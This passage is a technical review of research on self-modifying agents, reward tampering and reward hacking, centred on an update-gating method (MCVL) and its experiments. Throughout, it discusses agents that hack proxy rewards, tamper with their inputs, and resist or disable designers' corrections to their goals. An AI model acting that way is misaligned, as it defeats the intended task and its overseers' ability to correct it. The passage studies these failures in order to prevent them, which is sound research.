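Hibbard also proved a version of the goal-preservation argument. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) proved a stronger version in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and showed when the argument fails. In their model, every action combines a move in the world with a choice of what the agent will be at the next step. Under policy modification, the agent picks its next policy. Under utility modification, it picks its next utility function, which changes its policy indirectly. The agent can make any change at any time, so a proof that it makes no harmful changes also covers agents with fewer options.

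In this model, a policy is a rule that maps the agent's whole history to an action. A standard learning algorithm follows one such rule throughout, even as its behaviour improves, so ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification. Applying the theory to training requires treating each learning update as a change that the agent may accept or refuse, as Opryshko and colleagues do in their algorithm.

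The paper's main example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. After each entry, it receives the state of the game and a reward between 0 and 1, and its utility is that reward. Because of a bug, the interface also accepts a command that replaces the agent's utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether the agent uses the command depends on which utility function it uses to evaluate the future and whether it foresees how the change will affect its play.

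An invented example shows the difference. Honest play earns 0.6 per step, and the discount factor is 0.95 as before, so no policy can earn more than 20. The move the agent makes at the same time as the change is still good, but afterwards every move looks equally good to it, so it plays at random and earns only 0.1 per step by the original standard.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects its future moves to come from | Value of no change | Value of setting utility to 1 |
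|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have then | Its present policy | 12 | 20 |
| Ignorant | Its present utility function | Its present policy | 12 | 12 |
| Realistic | Its present utility function | The policy it will have then | 12 | 2.5 |

The realistic agent's 2.5 is 0.6 for the current move plus 0.1 for each later step, or $0.6 + 0.95 \times 20 \times 0.1$. In general, it values an action $a$ that installs the policy $\pi'$ as

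$$Q(a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,u_{\text{now}} + \gamma\, V_{\text{now}}^{\pi'}\,\big]$$

where $u_{\text{now}}$ is the utility of the next outcome and $V_{\text{now}}^{\pi'}$ is the value of letting $\pi'$ act from then on. The present utility function supplies both numbers.

Theorem 14 shows that always setting its utility to 1 is an optimal policy for the hedonistic agent, because no policy can be worth more than 20. This holds even if the agent foresees how badly it will play afterwards, since it will score that play by its new utility function. Everitt, Filan and colleagues consider this the most dangerous of the three designs. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep receiving its perfect score, which could make it hard to stop.

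The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification because, by Theorem 15, it assigns the same value to two policies that differ only in how they modify it. It has no reason to issue or avoid the command, so it may damage itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and breaks its own computer. Hibbard's earlier result does not rule this out, because he proved only that *some* optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. That is true even for the ignorant agent, which might happen to choose such a policy.

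Theorem 16 is about the realistic agent, and it covers every optimal policy. If the agent starts with a policy that is optimal by its realistic values, every policy it later installs will also act optimally by the original utility function. To see why, imagine a replacement policy that would choose a worse move after some observation. Keeping the original policy is at least as good after every other observation and strictly better after that one. The agent gives every observation some probability, so the replacement has a lower expected value and an optimal agent won't install it. The same reasoning then applies at the next step, and so on. (The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to. A new policy may be terrible in situations that it never reaches.)

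Many practical algorithms don't meet these conditions. Everitt, Lea and Hutter point out in *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) that model-free agents, which learn which actions lead to reward without predicting their consequences, do not evaluate future scenarios by their current utility function. Q-learning, a widely used algorithm, estimates the value of each action as if the agent will always act optimally later, so it doesn't account for how a modification would change the agent's behaviour. A third condition is that the utility function must not favour self-modification, but a learned utility function might.

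### What the rule costs and what it leaves open

The realistic agent loses nothing by its own standard. It declines a change that appears to be worth 20 because the change is really worth 2.5, and it can still adopt any change that doesn't lower its original utility, such as faster code that plays the same chess. Everitt, Filan and colleagues consider it an advantage that the utility function doesn't have to penalize self-modification, because a penalty that spared the useful changes would be hard to write.

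An agent that judges changes by its present goals may still make drastic ones. Schmidhuber notes that if a task rewards endless repetition of one simple action, a Gödel machine may delete most of its own software, including the proof searcher. GreaterWrong's *Simpleton Gambit* describes a similar thought experiment, in which an agent can collect an enormous reward by making itself unable to choose any further actions. A utility maximiser accepts the offer. If it was wrong about the reward, it ends up with very little and can no longer act to fix this.

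All of this measures performance by the agent's first utility function, which Everitt, Filan and colleagues assume captures what the designers want. They acknowledge that safety against self-modification helps little if that assumption is false. An agent whose present goal is a flawed proxy will approve of hacking that proxy, as in the case of the boat that circled the lagoon.

Because the realistic agent protects its current goal, it will also resist its designers' attempts to correct a bad utility function. If the designers planned for that function to improve with experience, the agent has an incentive to modify itself to stop learning. It may also modify itself to stop exploring, since trying uncertain actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run, and then get stuck with a wrong model of the world. In that case, goal preservation could reduce performance even by the designers'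 own measure.

The agent's inputs, which the paper calls percepts, also remain open to tampering. Theorem 16 shows that the chess agent won't rewrite its utility function, but that function only returns the reward in the latest percept. If the agent can alter the chessboard program so that it reports wins, doing so serves the agent's present goal.

### When people need to correct the goal

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019, revised 2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues apply the rule to agents whose reward function can change while they work, a solution they credit to Schmidhuber. At step $k$, an ordinary agent plans to maximise $\sum_t R(S_t; \Theta_t)$, where $S_t$ is the state at a later step $t$ and $\Theta_t$ stands for the reward function in place by then. An agent that optimises its current reward function instead maximises $\sum_t R(S_t;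 \Theta_k)$. It scores all future states by the function in place at step $k$, so it can't raise its score simply by switching to one that gives higher rewards.

In one example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area on a small grid. The designers want diamonds and no rocks, but the initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the function. The agent can also step on two squares that flip the reward for rocks or diamonds between −1 and +1.

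An ordinary agent sets both rewards to +1 and collects everything. With two rocks and one diamond, for example, it then receives 3 per step, while the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. An agent that optimises its current reward function may anticipate how a new function would change its later behaviour. If so, it avoids the user, leaves the squares alone and gathers the rocks, for an intended reward of −2. If it instead plans as if its current function will always guide it, it has no reason to avoid the user or seek out the squares. The user corrects it, and it gathers the diamond for an intended reward of +1.

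The foresight that protected the chess agent does harm here, because the goal it protects is wrong. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues say that the choice between agents with and without foresight depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. Agents without foresight have a weakness too. If the reward function changes halfway, they may spend a while bringing rocks in and then have to take them out again.

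In the paper, an agent has an incentive to cause an event if it can do so and the event would increase its reward. The paper proves that the only incentive an agent with foresight may have concerning its reward function is to preserve it, and that an agent without foresight has no incentive concerning it. Both results assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions and that rewards depend only on the state of the world. The result for the agent with foresight also assumes that the reward function carries no information about what will happen next. These assumptions can fail in practice. For instance, if other agents can read an agent's reward function, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

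Another option is an agent that tries to maximise the reward function the user *intends* and treats the user's corrections as evidence about it. In the example, this agent goes to the user as soon as possible. It plans ahead without defending a mistake, but if its assumptions about how people give feedback are wrong, it may dismiss a valid correction as uninformative. It may also seek information in unwelcome ways, such as interrogating the user.

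None of these designs stops an agent from feeding false inputs to its reward function. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and stop driving. To prevent this, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues build on Hibbard's idea and compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world, which works if the reward function can interpret those beliefs correctly. They leave open how to specify a good reward function, so an agent can still exploit a flawed one without tampering with anything.

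### Agents that plan imperfectly

Theorem 16 requires an agent that always chooses the best available action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the same model but relax this requirement. Their imperfect optimiser makes a first choice whose expected value is within a small amount $\epsilon$ of the best possible. They then ask how much of the value still available at step $t$ such an agent might lose. In expectation, the loss can be as large as

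$$\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The reason is discounting. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts as only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ when the agent makes its first choice, so a disaster far enough in the future stays within the tolerance $\epsilon$. With a discount factor of 0.95, a maximum value of 20 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.1, the possible loss starts at 0.1, grows by about 5 percent per step, and reaches 1.2 at step 50 and 16 at step 100. From step 105 onward, the agent could lose the full 20.

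Tětek and colleagues show that this can nearly happen. They construct a chain of policies, each of which installs the next. With the numbers above, the policies act perfectly for 104 steps and then choose the worthless action forever. From the start, that endless failure appears to reduce value by just under 0.1, so the first policy counts as nearly optimal. If the agent could not modify itself and its one policy were within 0.1 of the best in every situation, it would never get this bad. Self-modification removes that protection because only the first policy has to be within 0.1 of the best.

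An agent with imperfect knowledge makes mistakes, but self-modification doesn't compound them if the agent optimises perfectly. Tětek and colleagues consider such agents with a slightly wrong utility function, a slightly wrong model of the world, or a discount factor that is too low. Each agent takes the best action according to its own knowledge and rejects any modification that would make its later choices worse by that standard. If its utility function is off by at most $e$ at each step, the loss is at most $2e/(1-\gamma)$, however long the agent has run. With an error of 0.01, that is 0.4 out of 20. An error of 0.01 in its predictions can cause a larger loss, up to about 6.4, but this limit doesn't grow over time either.

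The exponential result is a worst case, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect optimiser will deteriorate this way. It assumes an agent that can modify itself without limit and that nobody corrects. If the designers themselves care less about later steps, the total loss by their own measure stays within $\epsilon$. The danger is greater when they discount the future only to make the computation manageable, which Tětek and colleagues consider more likely. Any practical learning system optimises imperfectly, so Theorem 16 does not guarantee that its later versions will keep pursuing the original goal.

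The more reassuring result on imperfect knowledge holds only for small errors. The bound depends on the largest error in the utility function, wherever it occurs. With these numbers, an error of 0.5 in even one kind of situation makes the bound 20, the most that the agent could lose. The error is large in loopholes such as the CoastRunners lagoon, so the bound gives no protection against them.

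## Screening each piece of experience before learning from it

The proof that a goal-preserving agent won't harm itself covers only perfect planners, and no trained neural network is one. But a network can approximately follow the same rule by checking each experience before learning from it. Opryshko and colleagues built agents that do this with Modification-Considering Value Learning (MCVL), which treats each new experience as a proposed change to the agent. When an experience is suspicious, MCVL trains one copy of the agent with it and one without, then compares the copies using the agent's current estimate of what is worth doing. If the copy trained with the experience scores worse, the agent discards that experience.

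In seven simulated tasks, this update gate prevented reward hacking, and the agents performed about as well as agents trained on the true reward. But the gate can only be as accurate as its estimates, which come mostly from what the agent learned before it first encountered a hack.

### What the agent learns first

MCVL is an addition to an existing learning algorithm. That algorithm must learn from stored experience, and it must learn a value function, $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and continuing from there. Each time the agent acts, it records a transition, made up of the state, the action, the observed reward and the next state. Transitions collect in a replay buffer. Training updates the value function using random batches from this buffer, so a transition that never enters it can't affect what the agent learns.

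Opryshko and colleagues used two standard algorithms of this kind. DDQN handles tasks with a few separate actions, such as moving up or down. TD3 trains an extra network to choose actions on a continuous scale, such as the torques in a robot's joints.

To recognise a hack, the agent needs some idea of the intended task, which a flawed reward can't supply. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a gardening agent that earns reward for every tomato that looks watered. If the agent puts a bucket over its head, all the tomatoes look watered. Leike and colleagues ask how the agent could know that the bucket isn't an ingenious sprinkler.

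MCVL relies on seed data, a starting set of transitions that contains no hacks. In tasks where random behaviour would soon find the hack, the researchers collected seed data in a "Safe" copy of the task with the loophole removed. In the others, they let the agent act at random in the real task, since it was very unlikely to trigger the hack by accident. All the seed data contain ordinary observed rewards, and nobody labels them with the true reward.

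A designer who can build a Safe copy already knows where the loophole is. Tests that use a Safe copy can show that the gate works, but they are weak evidence that it would catch a hack nobody foresaw. The tasks with random seed data come closer to testing that.

From the seed data, the agent trains a reward model $\hat R$, which predicts the observed reward for each state and action, and a first version of the value function $\hat Q$. Together they form the evaluator, which scores a run of $n$ steps as

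$$\hat G_n = \sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t \hat R(s_t, a_t) + \gamma^n \hat Q(s_n, a_n)$$

The reward model scores the first $n$ steps, and the value function estimates the value of everything after them. The formula doesn't include the observed reward, so a loophole that yields reward during a test run adds nothing to the score unless the reward model already predicts that reward.

### How the gate works

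After this preparation, the agent starts on the full task, loophole included. At every step the algorithm does the following:

1. The agent acts and observes a transition. If the reward is close to what the reward model predicted, the transition goes straight into the buffer, and the algorithm skips to step 5.
2. Otherwise, the algorithm makes two copies of the agent's networks and trains both for the same number of updates. One copy learns from the existing buffer alone. The other also gets the new transition, which the algorithm adds to every training batch.
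3. Both copies act for $n$ steps from the same starting states, and the evaluator scores the runs. The algorithm averages the scores over many runs.
4. If the copy with the new transition scores at least as high as the other, the transition enters the buffer. If it scores lower, the algorithm discards the transition and resets the environment to its start.
5. The real agent takes one ordinary training step on the buffer, which updates both the value function and the reward model.

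The evaluator is frozen only during a comparison. Between comparisons it keeps learning from the transitions in the buffer, so the standard the agent applies to new experience gradually changes.

Several details of the procedure fix flaws in earlier versions that let hacks through. At first the researchers trained a single copy with the new transition and compared it with the current agent. The copy sometimes scored higher just because it had trained for longer, which hid the harm done by the transition. When runs were too short, a hacking copy that stayed where it was could also outscore an honest copy that had to cross several low-reward states before reaching a good one.

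The method resets after a rejection because, when the agent carried on instead, it sometimes failed to detect a second hack in the same episode. The first transition was missing from the buffer, so nothing linked the second transition to the starting state, and the copy couldn't learn how to get there.

MCVL doesn't change how the agent explores. An agent with the gate may still find a loophole and collect the reward, but it shouldn't learn to repeat the exploit. The gate would act too late if a single exploit could do serious harm.

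### A worked case: moving a box

Opryshko and colleagues designed a small task called Box Moving to show the gate's decisions. The agent walks up and down a short corridor where some cells have arrows. Stepping on an arrow moves a box in that direction, and the task is to move the box up. When the box reaches the top, it jumps back to the centre, so the agent can always move it up again.

In the Safe version, the agent learns to move the box up. The full version adds a faulty cell at the bottom of the corridor that gives 5 points whenever the agent steps on it. To collect this reward repeatedly, the agent must keep stepping on down-arrows, which moves the box the wrong way. The best policy that doesn't exploit the faulty cell goes back and forth between two up-arrows.

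Suppose, with invented numbers, that playing as intended earns 1 point per step and that the hack alternates between a press that earns 5 points and a down-arrow that loses 1. The first time the agent steps on the faulty cell, the reward model predicts 0 but the agent receives 5, so the algorithm runs a check. The copy trained without this transition keeps moving the box up, while the copy trained with it learns to press the cell repeatedly.

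Over 30 steps, with a discount factor of 0.95, the pressing copy would collect about 33 points of observed reward and the honest copy about 16. But the evaluator adds nothing for the presses and still subtracts a point for each down-arrow, so it scores the pressing copy at about −8 and the honest one at 16 (leaving aside the value function's estimate of what comes after step 30). The gate rejects the transition, and the agent goes back to the start.

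In a third version of the task, "No-Hack", the 5 points come from a cell at the top of the corridor, where collecting them doesn't interfere with moving the box up. The first 5-point reward is just as far from the reward model's prediction, so the algorithm runs the same check. This time the copy that learns from the reward keeps moving the box up and its score doesn't fall, so the gate accepts the transition. The agent rejected no transitions in this version and learned the best policy.

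A simpler safeguard would discard every transition whose reward differs sharply from the prediction. The researchers tried this in Box Moving, and the agent failed to reach the best performance because it had discarded useful information along with the hacks. Comparing the copies lets the gate distinguish harmful surprises from harmless ones.

### What the gate guarantees

Opryshko and colleagues prove that the gate makes only limited mistakes if the evaluator is accurate. Let $\pi^+$ be the copy that learns from the new transition and $\pi^0$ the copy that doesn't. Assume that the evaluator's score for each copy is within $\epsilon$ of its true return, $J_{R^*}$. Three results follow:

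- **Safety:** if $J_{R^*}(\pi^+) < J_{R^*}(\pi^0) - 2\epsilon$, the gate rejects the transition.
- **Permissiveness:** if the gate rejects the transition, then $J_{R^*}(\pi^+) < J_{R^*}(\pi^0) + 2\epsilon$. It never rejects one that would raise the true return by more than $2\epsilon$.
- **Bounded degradation:** if the gate admits the transition, then $J_{R^*}(\pi^+) \geq J_{R^*}(\pi^0) - 2\epsilon$.

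The factor of 2 arises because the evaluator may overrate one copy by $\epsilon$ and underrate the other by $\epsilon$. Together, these errors can hide a true difference of up to $2\epsilon$, but no larger. Bounded degradation is the contrapositive of the safety result.

The size of $\epsilon$ depends on the two networks. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the reward model's largest error in any state and action, measured against the true reward, and $\epsilon_Q$ the value function's largest error. If the test runs follow the real dynamics of the environment and there are enough of them to average out chance, then

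$$\epsilon \leq \frac{1-\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}\,\epsilon_R + \gamma^n \epsilon_Q$$

With a discount factor of 0.95, runs of 30 steps, a reward error of 0.05 and a value error of 1, the first term is 15.7 × 0.05, or about 0.79, and the second is about 0.21. The evaluator may therefore be wrong by up to about 1.0, so the gate is certain to reject a transition only if it is one that would lower the true return by more than about 2.0.

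In the invented example with three policies, moving from the honest improvement to the hack lowers the true return from 6 to −1. That loss of 7 is far above the threshold, so the gate would certainly block the move. It would also certainly allow the move from the starting policy to the honest improvement, which gains 4. But it might block a gain from 2 to 3.5 or allow a drop from 6 to 4.5.

With these numbers, longer test runs don't change the bound, because a reward error of 0.05 per step adds up to 1 over an endless run, the same as the value error. If the value error were 5, the bound would be about 1.9 for runs of 30 steps and about 1.0 for runs of 100 steps. Opryshko and colleagues expect longer runs to help in practice, because the value function has not been trained on the copies' new behaviour and is likely to be the less accurate of the two networks.

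They also expect the gate to do better than the bound. The same evaluator scores both copies from the same starting states, so many of its errors should affect both scores equally and cancel out. That seems right for small, general errors, but it is less reassuring when the reward model is wrong about one particular loophole, because that error affects only the hacking copy's score.

The condition is hard to verify because it depends on the distance between the evaluator's scores and the true return, which nobody can measure outside an experiment. Even with a proof that the gate is safe for small $\epsilon$, a designer can't confirm that $\epsilon$ is small.

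### Small losses can add up

The bound applies to each transition separately, so it does not limit the total loss from many. With $\epsilon$ equal to 1, four admitted transitions that each reduce the true return by 1.75 could lower an agent's true return from 6 to −1. The gate always compares two copies that start from the current agent, so after a decline, both start from the lower level. By then, the evaluator may also have learned from the transitions that caused the decline.

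Regulators of medical software face a similar problem when a manufacturer keeps updating a product that uses machine learning. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) uses the term "bio-creep" for gradual deterioration through a series of approved updates. In its simulations, bio-creep occurred regularly under approval rules without error-rate guarantees. Rules that controlled the error rate limited bio-creep and still approved most useful updates. However, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) points out that such control can fail if the data change over time. This matters for a learning agent because its data change whenever its policy changes.

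Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, give the whole series of changes a single error budget. They test each proposed change against the current system on fresh data and adopt it only if there is strong evidence of improvement. With a total budget of 5 percent, test number $k$ may wrongly approve a change with a probability of at most

$$\alpha_k = \frac{0.05}{k(k+1)}$$

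That is 2.5 percent for the first test, 0.8 percent for the second and 0.05 percent for the tenth. The sum never exceeds 5 percent, however many tests follow, so the probability of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement also stays below 5 percent.

The budget makes later improvements harder to adopt. In one simulated setting, a test at the usual 5 percent level detected a modest but real improvement 29 percent of the time. A test at the level allowed for the tenth test detected it less than 5 percent of the time. Across four such settings, the single budget led to worse final performance than testing every change separately at 5 percent. The extra caution had little benefit because nearly all of the errors it prevented were adoptions of changes that had no effect.

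*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies a similar budget to coding agents that modify the software around them. If the gate rejects a modification, the agent still keeps the best code produced along the way, so caution wastes less work. MCVL has no equivalent because it discards rejected transitions.

An error budget would limit how often a gate approves a change that fails the gate's own test. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it can't repair a misspecified objective. For MCVL, the corresponding risk is an evaluator that gives high scores to the wrong things.

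### Results on seven tasks

Opryshko and colleagues tested the gate on four gridworlds (small games played on a grid) and three simulated robots. Two of the gridworlds come from Leike and colleagues, and a third is a variant of the rocks-and-diamonds game of Everitt, Hutter and colleagues. Opryshko's team added the loopholes to the robot tasks and modelled two of the loopholes on sensor faults.

| Task | What the designers want | Loophole |
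|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | Move a box up | A cell pays 5 points, but collecting them repeatedly moves the box down |
| Absent Supervisor | Reach a goal without crossing a punishment cell | Crossing costs nothing when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering | Keep tomatoes watered | A bucket makes every tomato look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | Bring diamonds and no rocks to a goal area | A switch changes the observed reward for a rock from −1 to +10 |
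| Reacher | Move the tip of a robot arm to a target | Holding the tip in one small area for 15 frames pays 50 points |
| Ant | Make a four-legged robot walk forward | Hitting the ground hard at speed pays ten times the contact force |
| HalfCheetah | Make a two-legged robot run forward | Dipping the front of the body low at speed earns a bonus |

The rewards for cheating are large. In Absent Supervisor, the agent gains 50 points for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, and the punishment is 30 points. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same game, reports an observed return of 47 and a true return of 17 for the unsupervised shortcut. In HalfCheetah, once the front tip is 23 centimetres below zero height, the bonus is one point for every millimetre below zero, so each step in that posture earns at least 230 points.

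The researchers compared agents that used the gate against three baselines: the same learning algorithm without the gate, an oracle trained on the true reward, and a frozen policy that stopped learning after the seed data. All started from the same pretrained networks. They ran each method ten times per task with different random seeds and recorded both the observed and true returns.

The unprotected agents pursued the loopholes at the expense of the intended tasks. The agents with the gate finished with a true return comparable to the oracle's in all seven tasks. In the robot tasks, they also did much better than the frozen policy. This is the best evidence that the gate allows real progress, because an agent that avoided hacks by learning nothing new would have stayed near the frozen policy's performance.

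In HalfCheetah, agents with the gate averaged slightly below the oracle, though the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers suspect that the gate sometimes rejected harmless transitions, or that the resets interrupted useful practice. They report the results as learning curves, with no table of final returns, so readers can't calculate precisely what share of the gap the agents closed. With ten runs per task, a small loss could also go unnoticed.

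In three gridworlds (Box Moving, Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering), the agents with the gate reached good performance in fewer steps than the oracle. The researchers tentatively suggest that rejecting transitions that would drastically change behaviour creates a gentler course of training. The step count excludes the work of training and testing the copies, so fewer steps don't mean that learning took less computing.

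The checks made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, mostly depending on how often the algorithm had to run them. On the same hardware, training took 135 minutes instead of 75 for Reacher, 206 instead of 68 for Ant, and 272 instead of 65 for HalfCheetah.

Checks must have been rare, because each one in the robot tasks required training two copies for 10,000 updates each. If those updates took about as long as ordinary training steps, the extra time for HalfCheetah would allow fewer than 200 checks in a million steps. Nearly all transitions would then have entered the buffer without a comparison.

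The procedure depends on its first step, which selects for checking only the transitions whose reward exceeds the reward model's prediction by more than a threshold. In Box Moving, checking only these transitions worked about as well as checking all of them. But a hack gets past this filter if each transition's reward is only slightly higher than predicted. The model then learns from those transitions and predicts a slightly higher reward next time. The researchers state that the method requires any hack to raise the reward above the prediction by more than the threshold.

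### The copies have to learn the hack

Each comparison requires a lot of training because the gate detects a hack by letting one of the copies learn it. The researchers also tried comparing the policy before and after each single training update. This takes much less computation but didn't reliably prevent hacking, because one update hardly alters what the agent does. Behaviour changes only after the value function assigns the hack a high value, and by then the evaluator accepts it.

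A longer forecast gives the new transition time to visibly change the copy's behaviour, while the evaluator stays as it was before the hack. In Box Moving, 500 updates per copy were enough. With too few updates, the gate missed some harmful transitions, so it slowed the learning of the hack but didn't stop it.

The same reasoning explains why punishing hacks worked less well than discarding them. In one test, the researchers kept each rejected transition in the buffer but replaced its reward with a large penalty. This discouraged both the agent and its copies from hacking. When a copy trained on a new hacking transition, it no longer learned the hack, so its score didn't drop and the gate couldn't detect the transition.

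### What detection depends on

Without seed data, agents with the gate behaved just like unprotected ones in Box Moving. But a small amount was enough. Some runs avoided the hack after 100 training steps in the Safe version, and all of them did after 300. Most of these agents hadn't yet learned the best policy there, so the evaluator needs only a rough idea of what earns reward, and the agent can learn how to earn it later.

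The gate also needs a way to predict what each copy would do. In most of the experiments, the copies acted in the real simulator, which isn't possible for a robot that can't try out actions before taking them. In Box Moving, the researchers instead trained a small network on 50 episodes of random play to predict the next observation. The agents still avoided the hack and matched the oracle. Both copies use the same predictions, so the predictions only have to be good enough to rank the hack below honest play. Nobody has yet shown that this works for the more complicated tasks.

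For Tomato Watering, the researchers also had to supply a world model that tracks the tomatoes' actual condition, whatever the agent sees. If the test runs had shown the evaluator only the agent's view from inside the bucket, every tomato would have looked watered and the hack would have scored well. The researchers compare this to a person in virtual reality who still knows where they are physically. The approach applies Hibbard's proposal to compute utility from a model of the world instead of from raw observations. However, it leaves the hardest part, supplying an accurate world model, to the designers. An agent that had to learn the model through a sensor that gives false readings might build those errors into it.

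The gate detected hacks less reliably when the full task differed from the seed setting. In one test, the researchers raised the number of supervisors shown in Absent Supervisor from one to ten. This changed only what the agent saw, but the reward model's predictions became badly wrong, and the gate caught hacks less consistently. In another test, they removed two walls after the Safe training, which opened a shorter honest route to the goal. Agents could learn this route even though it was absent from the seed data, so the gate did allow an improvement beyond the seed setting. But it also became less reliable at rejecting the shortcut through the punishment cell.

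Both changes are far smaller than the difference between most training environments and the places where people use the resulting systems. An agent has the most to learn in new situations, where an evaluator trained on old data is least trustworthy.

### What the gate adds to a frozen reward model

The reward model alone might explain the success, so the researchers also trained agents on a frozen reward model without the gate. They froze it because, without the gate, a reward model that kept learning would have learned the loophole's rewards too. This simpler method matched the oracle in every task except Absent Supervisor and Tomato Watering.

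Freezing the reward model failed badly in Absent Supervisor. Nine of ten runs finished below the worst oracle run, while the agents with the gate stayed level with the oracle. The agents with the frozen model also had a low observed return, so they weren't exploiting the designers' flawed reward. They were following a reward model that was trained only on episodes with a supervisor and made poor predictions without one. A frozen model can't correct such errors. The gate may have avoided this failure because it lets the reward model keep learning from the transitions it admits.

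Without the gate, training also failed in Tomato Watering, where the observed return was high but the true return fell. But the comparison isn't fair, because only the gate used a world model that accounted for the bucket's effect on the observed return.

The difference was smaller in the robot tasks. In Ant, agents with the frozen reward model collected about 2.7 times the observed return of agents with the gate, which suggests that some were picking up the bonus. Three of ten runs with the frozen model ended below the worst oracle run in Ant, compared with two with the gate. In HalfCheetah, the counts were three and one. Differences of one or two runs in ten could easily be due to chance.

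The evidence for preferring the gate to a frozen reward model therefore comes mainly from one gridworld. The frozen model needs no forecasting, so it is a sensible first choice where the seed data cover the situations the agent will meet. Opryshko and colleagues expect the gate to matter more where a small seed set can't capture the true reward.

Results for language models also differ. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes training in which all of the reward came from a frozen critic, a network that had already learned to predict success, and nothing checked the answers. On four tests of mathematics and science, the starting model averaged 40.0 percent, the model trained with the critic averaged 41.1 percent, and a model trained with checked answers averaged 41.8 percent. Training with the critic therefore achieved about 61 percent of the gain from training with checked answers, but both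 gains were small.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that extended training did harm when the reward came from scoring answers against a checklist. On medical questions of a kind the model hadn't trained on, a more trustworthy score rose along with the checklist score until about step 240, peaking at 31.2 percent. It then fell while the checklist score kept rising to 72 percent. A source of reward that stays unchanged can keep working for a whole training run, but keeping it unchanged doesn't remove its errors.

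### Why the boat would still circle

The gate can only stop an agent from learning to value something new, so it doesn't protect against a hack that the agent's evaluator already scores highly. In the game CoastRunners, for example, OpenAI's agent found a lagoon where it could hit the same three targets forever, and hitting targets also earned points on an ordinary lap.

Checking every transition wouldn't help. If a boat on the course hits a target every ten steps and a circling boat hits one every three, then over 30 steps with a discount factor of 0.95, the evaluator scores the lap at about 1.6 and the circling at about 5.2. The copy that learns to circle scores higher, so the gate admits the transition. Once the agent circles routinely, the gate might reject experience that would lead it back to the race, because finishing scores worse. Opryshko and colleagues warn that a badly calibrated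 evaluator can entrench bad preferences in this way.

The guarantees hold in this example only because they are too loose to rule out any loss at stake in it. If the true reward is for finishing the race and the targets are worth nothing, the reward model is wrong by 1 point at every target. With an error of that size, the formula allows the evaluator to be wrong by more than 15 points over a 30-step run. The gate is then guaranteed to reject only losses of more than 30 points, which is far more than is at stake in these runs.

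A hack can pass the gate even when it earns no more than the intended behavior. Leike and colleagues built a grid version of the boat race in which the agent earns 3 points for entering an arrow tile in the right direction. Moving back and forth over one tile earns as much as sailing round the track. An evaluator that had learned the value of the tiles would give both policies the same score, and the gate would let the hack through because it admits ties.

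The remedy for this kind of hack is a better reward. Points for targets are a shaping reward, a payment for partial progress that makes a task easier to learn. DeepMind (2020) notes that in CoastRunners this payment changed the best policy from finishing the race to going in circles. Potential-based shaping avoids the problem by paying for the change in some measure of progress, $\Phi$:

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

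If $\Phi$ measures how far along the course the boat is, moving forward earns points and moving back loses them. A boat that circles ends each loop where it began, so its gains and losses cancel (exactly, if there is no discounting). Opryshko and colleagues recommend using the gate alongside this kind of reward design.

OpenAI suggested other remedies, including having the agent learn from demonstrations. Human players nearly always try to finish the race, so an agent that imitated them would do the same. MCVL could use those players' laps as seed data, but its reward model would learn only how many points each action earned, so it would still score the lagoon above finishing the race.

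## Limiting how far the policy may move or plan

Training can penalise an agent for straying from a trusted reference policy while it pursues the proxy reward, which doesn't require detecting a hack. In CoastRunners, for example, a penalty for driving very differently from people would have left the boat with little incentive to circle the lagoon.

The drawback is that improving a policy also means changing it, so a penalty strong enough to keep the boat out of the lagoon might also stop it from learning to race faster than people do. Whether a penalty can prevent the hack without preventing the improvement depends on how far each lies from the reference policy and how the designers measure that distance. A related safeguard lets the policy change freely but stops the agent from planning far ahead, since many hacks take several steps to set up.

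### What a correlated proxy guarantees

Designers usually choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward in the behaviour they are used to seeing, as average speed does in ordinary traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues formalise this by defining a correlated proxy as a reward function whose correlation $r$ with the true reward is above zero across the states and actions that the reference policy visits. The two rewards may differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy never visits.

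Their definition counts an agent as reward hacking when it performs worse than the reference policy. This requirement refines the definition by excluding cases where the training reward was never a reasonable proxy, such as an agent that does badly because it was trained on the negative of the true reward.

A reward model learned from data meets the requirement if it is accurate enough. If its mean squared error on the reference policy's behaviour is at most 20 percent of the true reward's variance, its correlation with the true reward is at least 0.8.

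The main result, Theorem 5.1, uses the correlation to limit how much damage the proxy can do. It needs a measure of distance between policies. Rescale each occupancy measure so that it adds up to 1, which makes $\eta_\pi(s,a)$ the share of time that a policy spends on each combination of state and action. The return then becomes an average reward per step. The chi-squared divergence from the reference policy is

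$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\eta_\pi(s,a) - \eta_{\text{ref}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\eta_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$$

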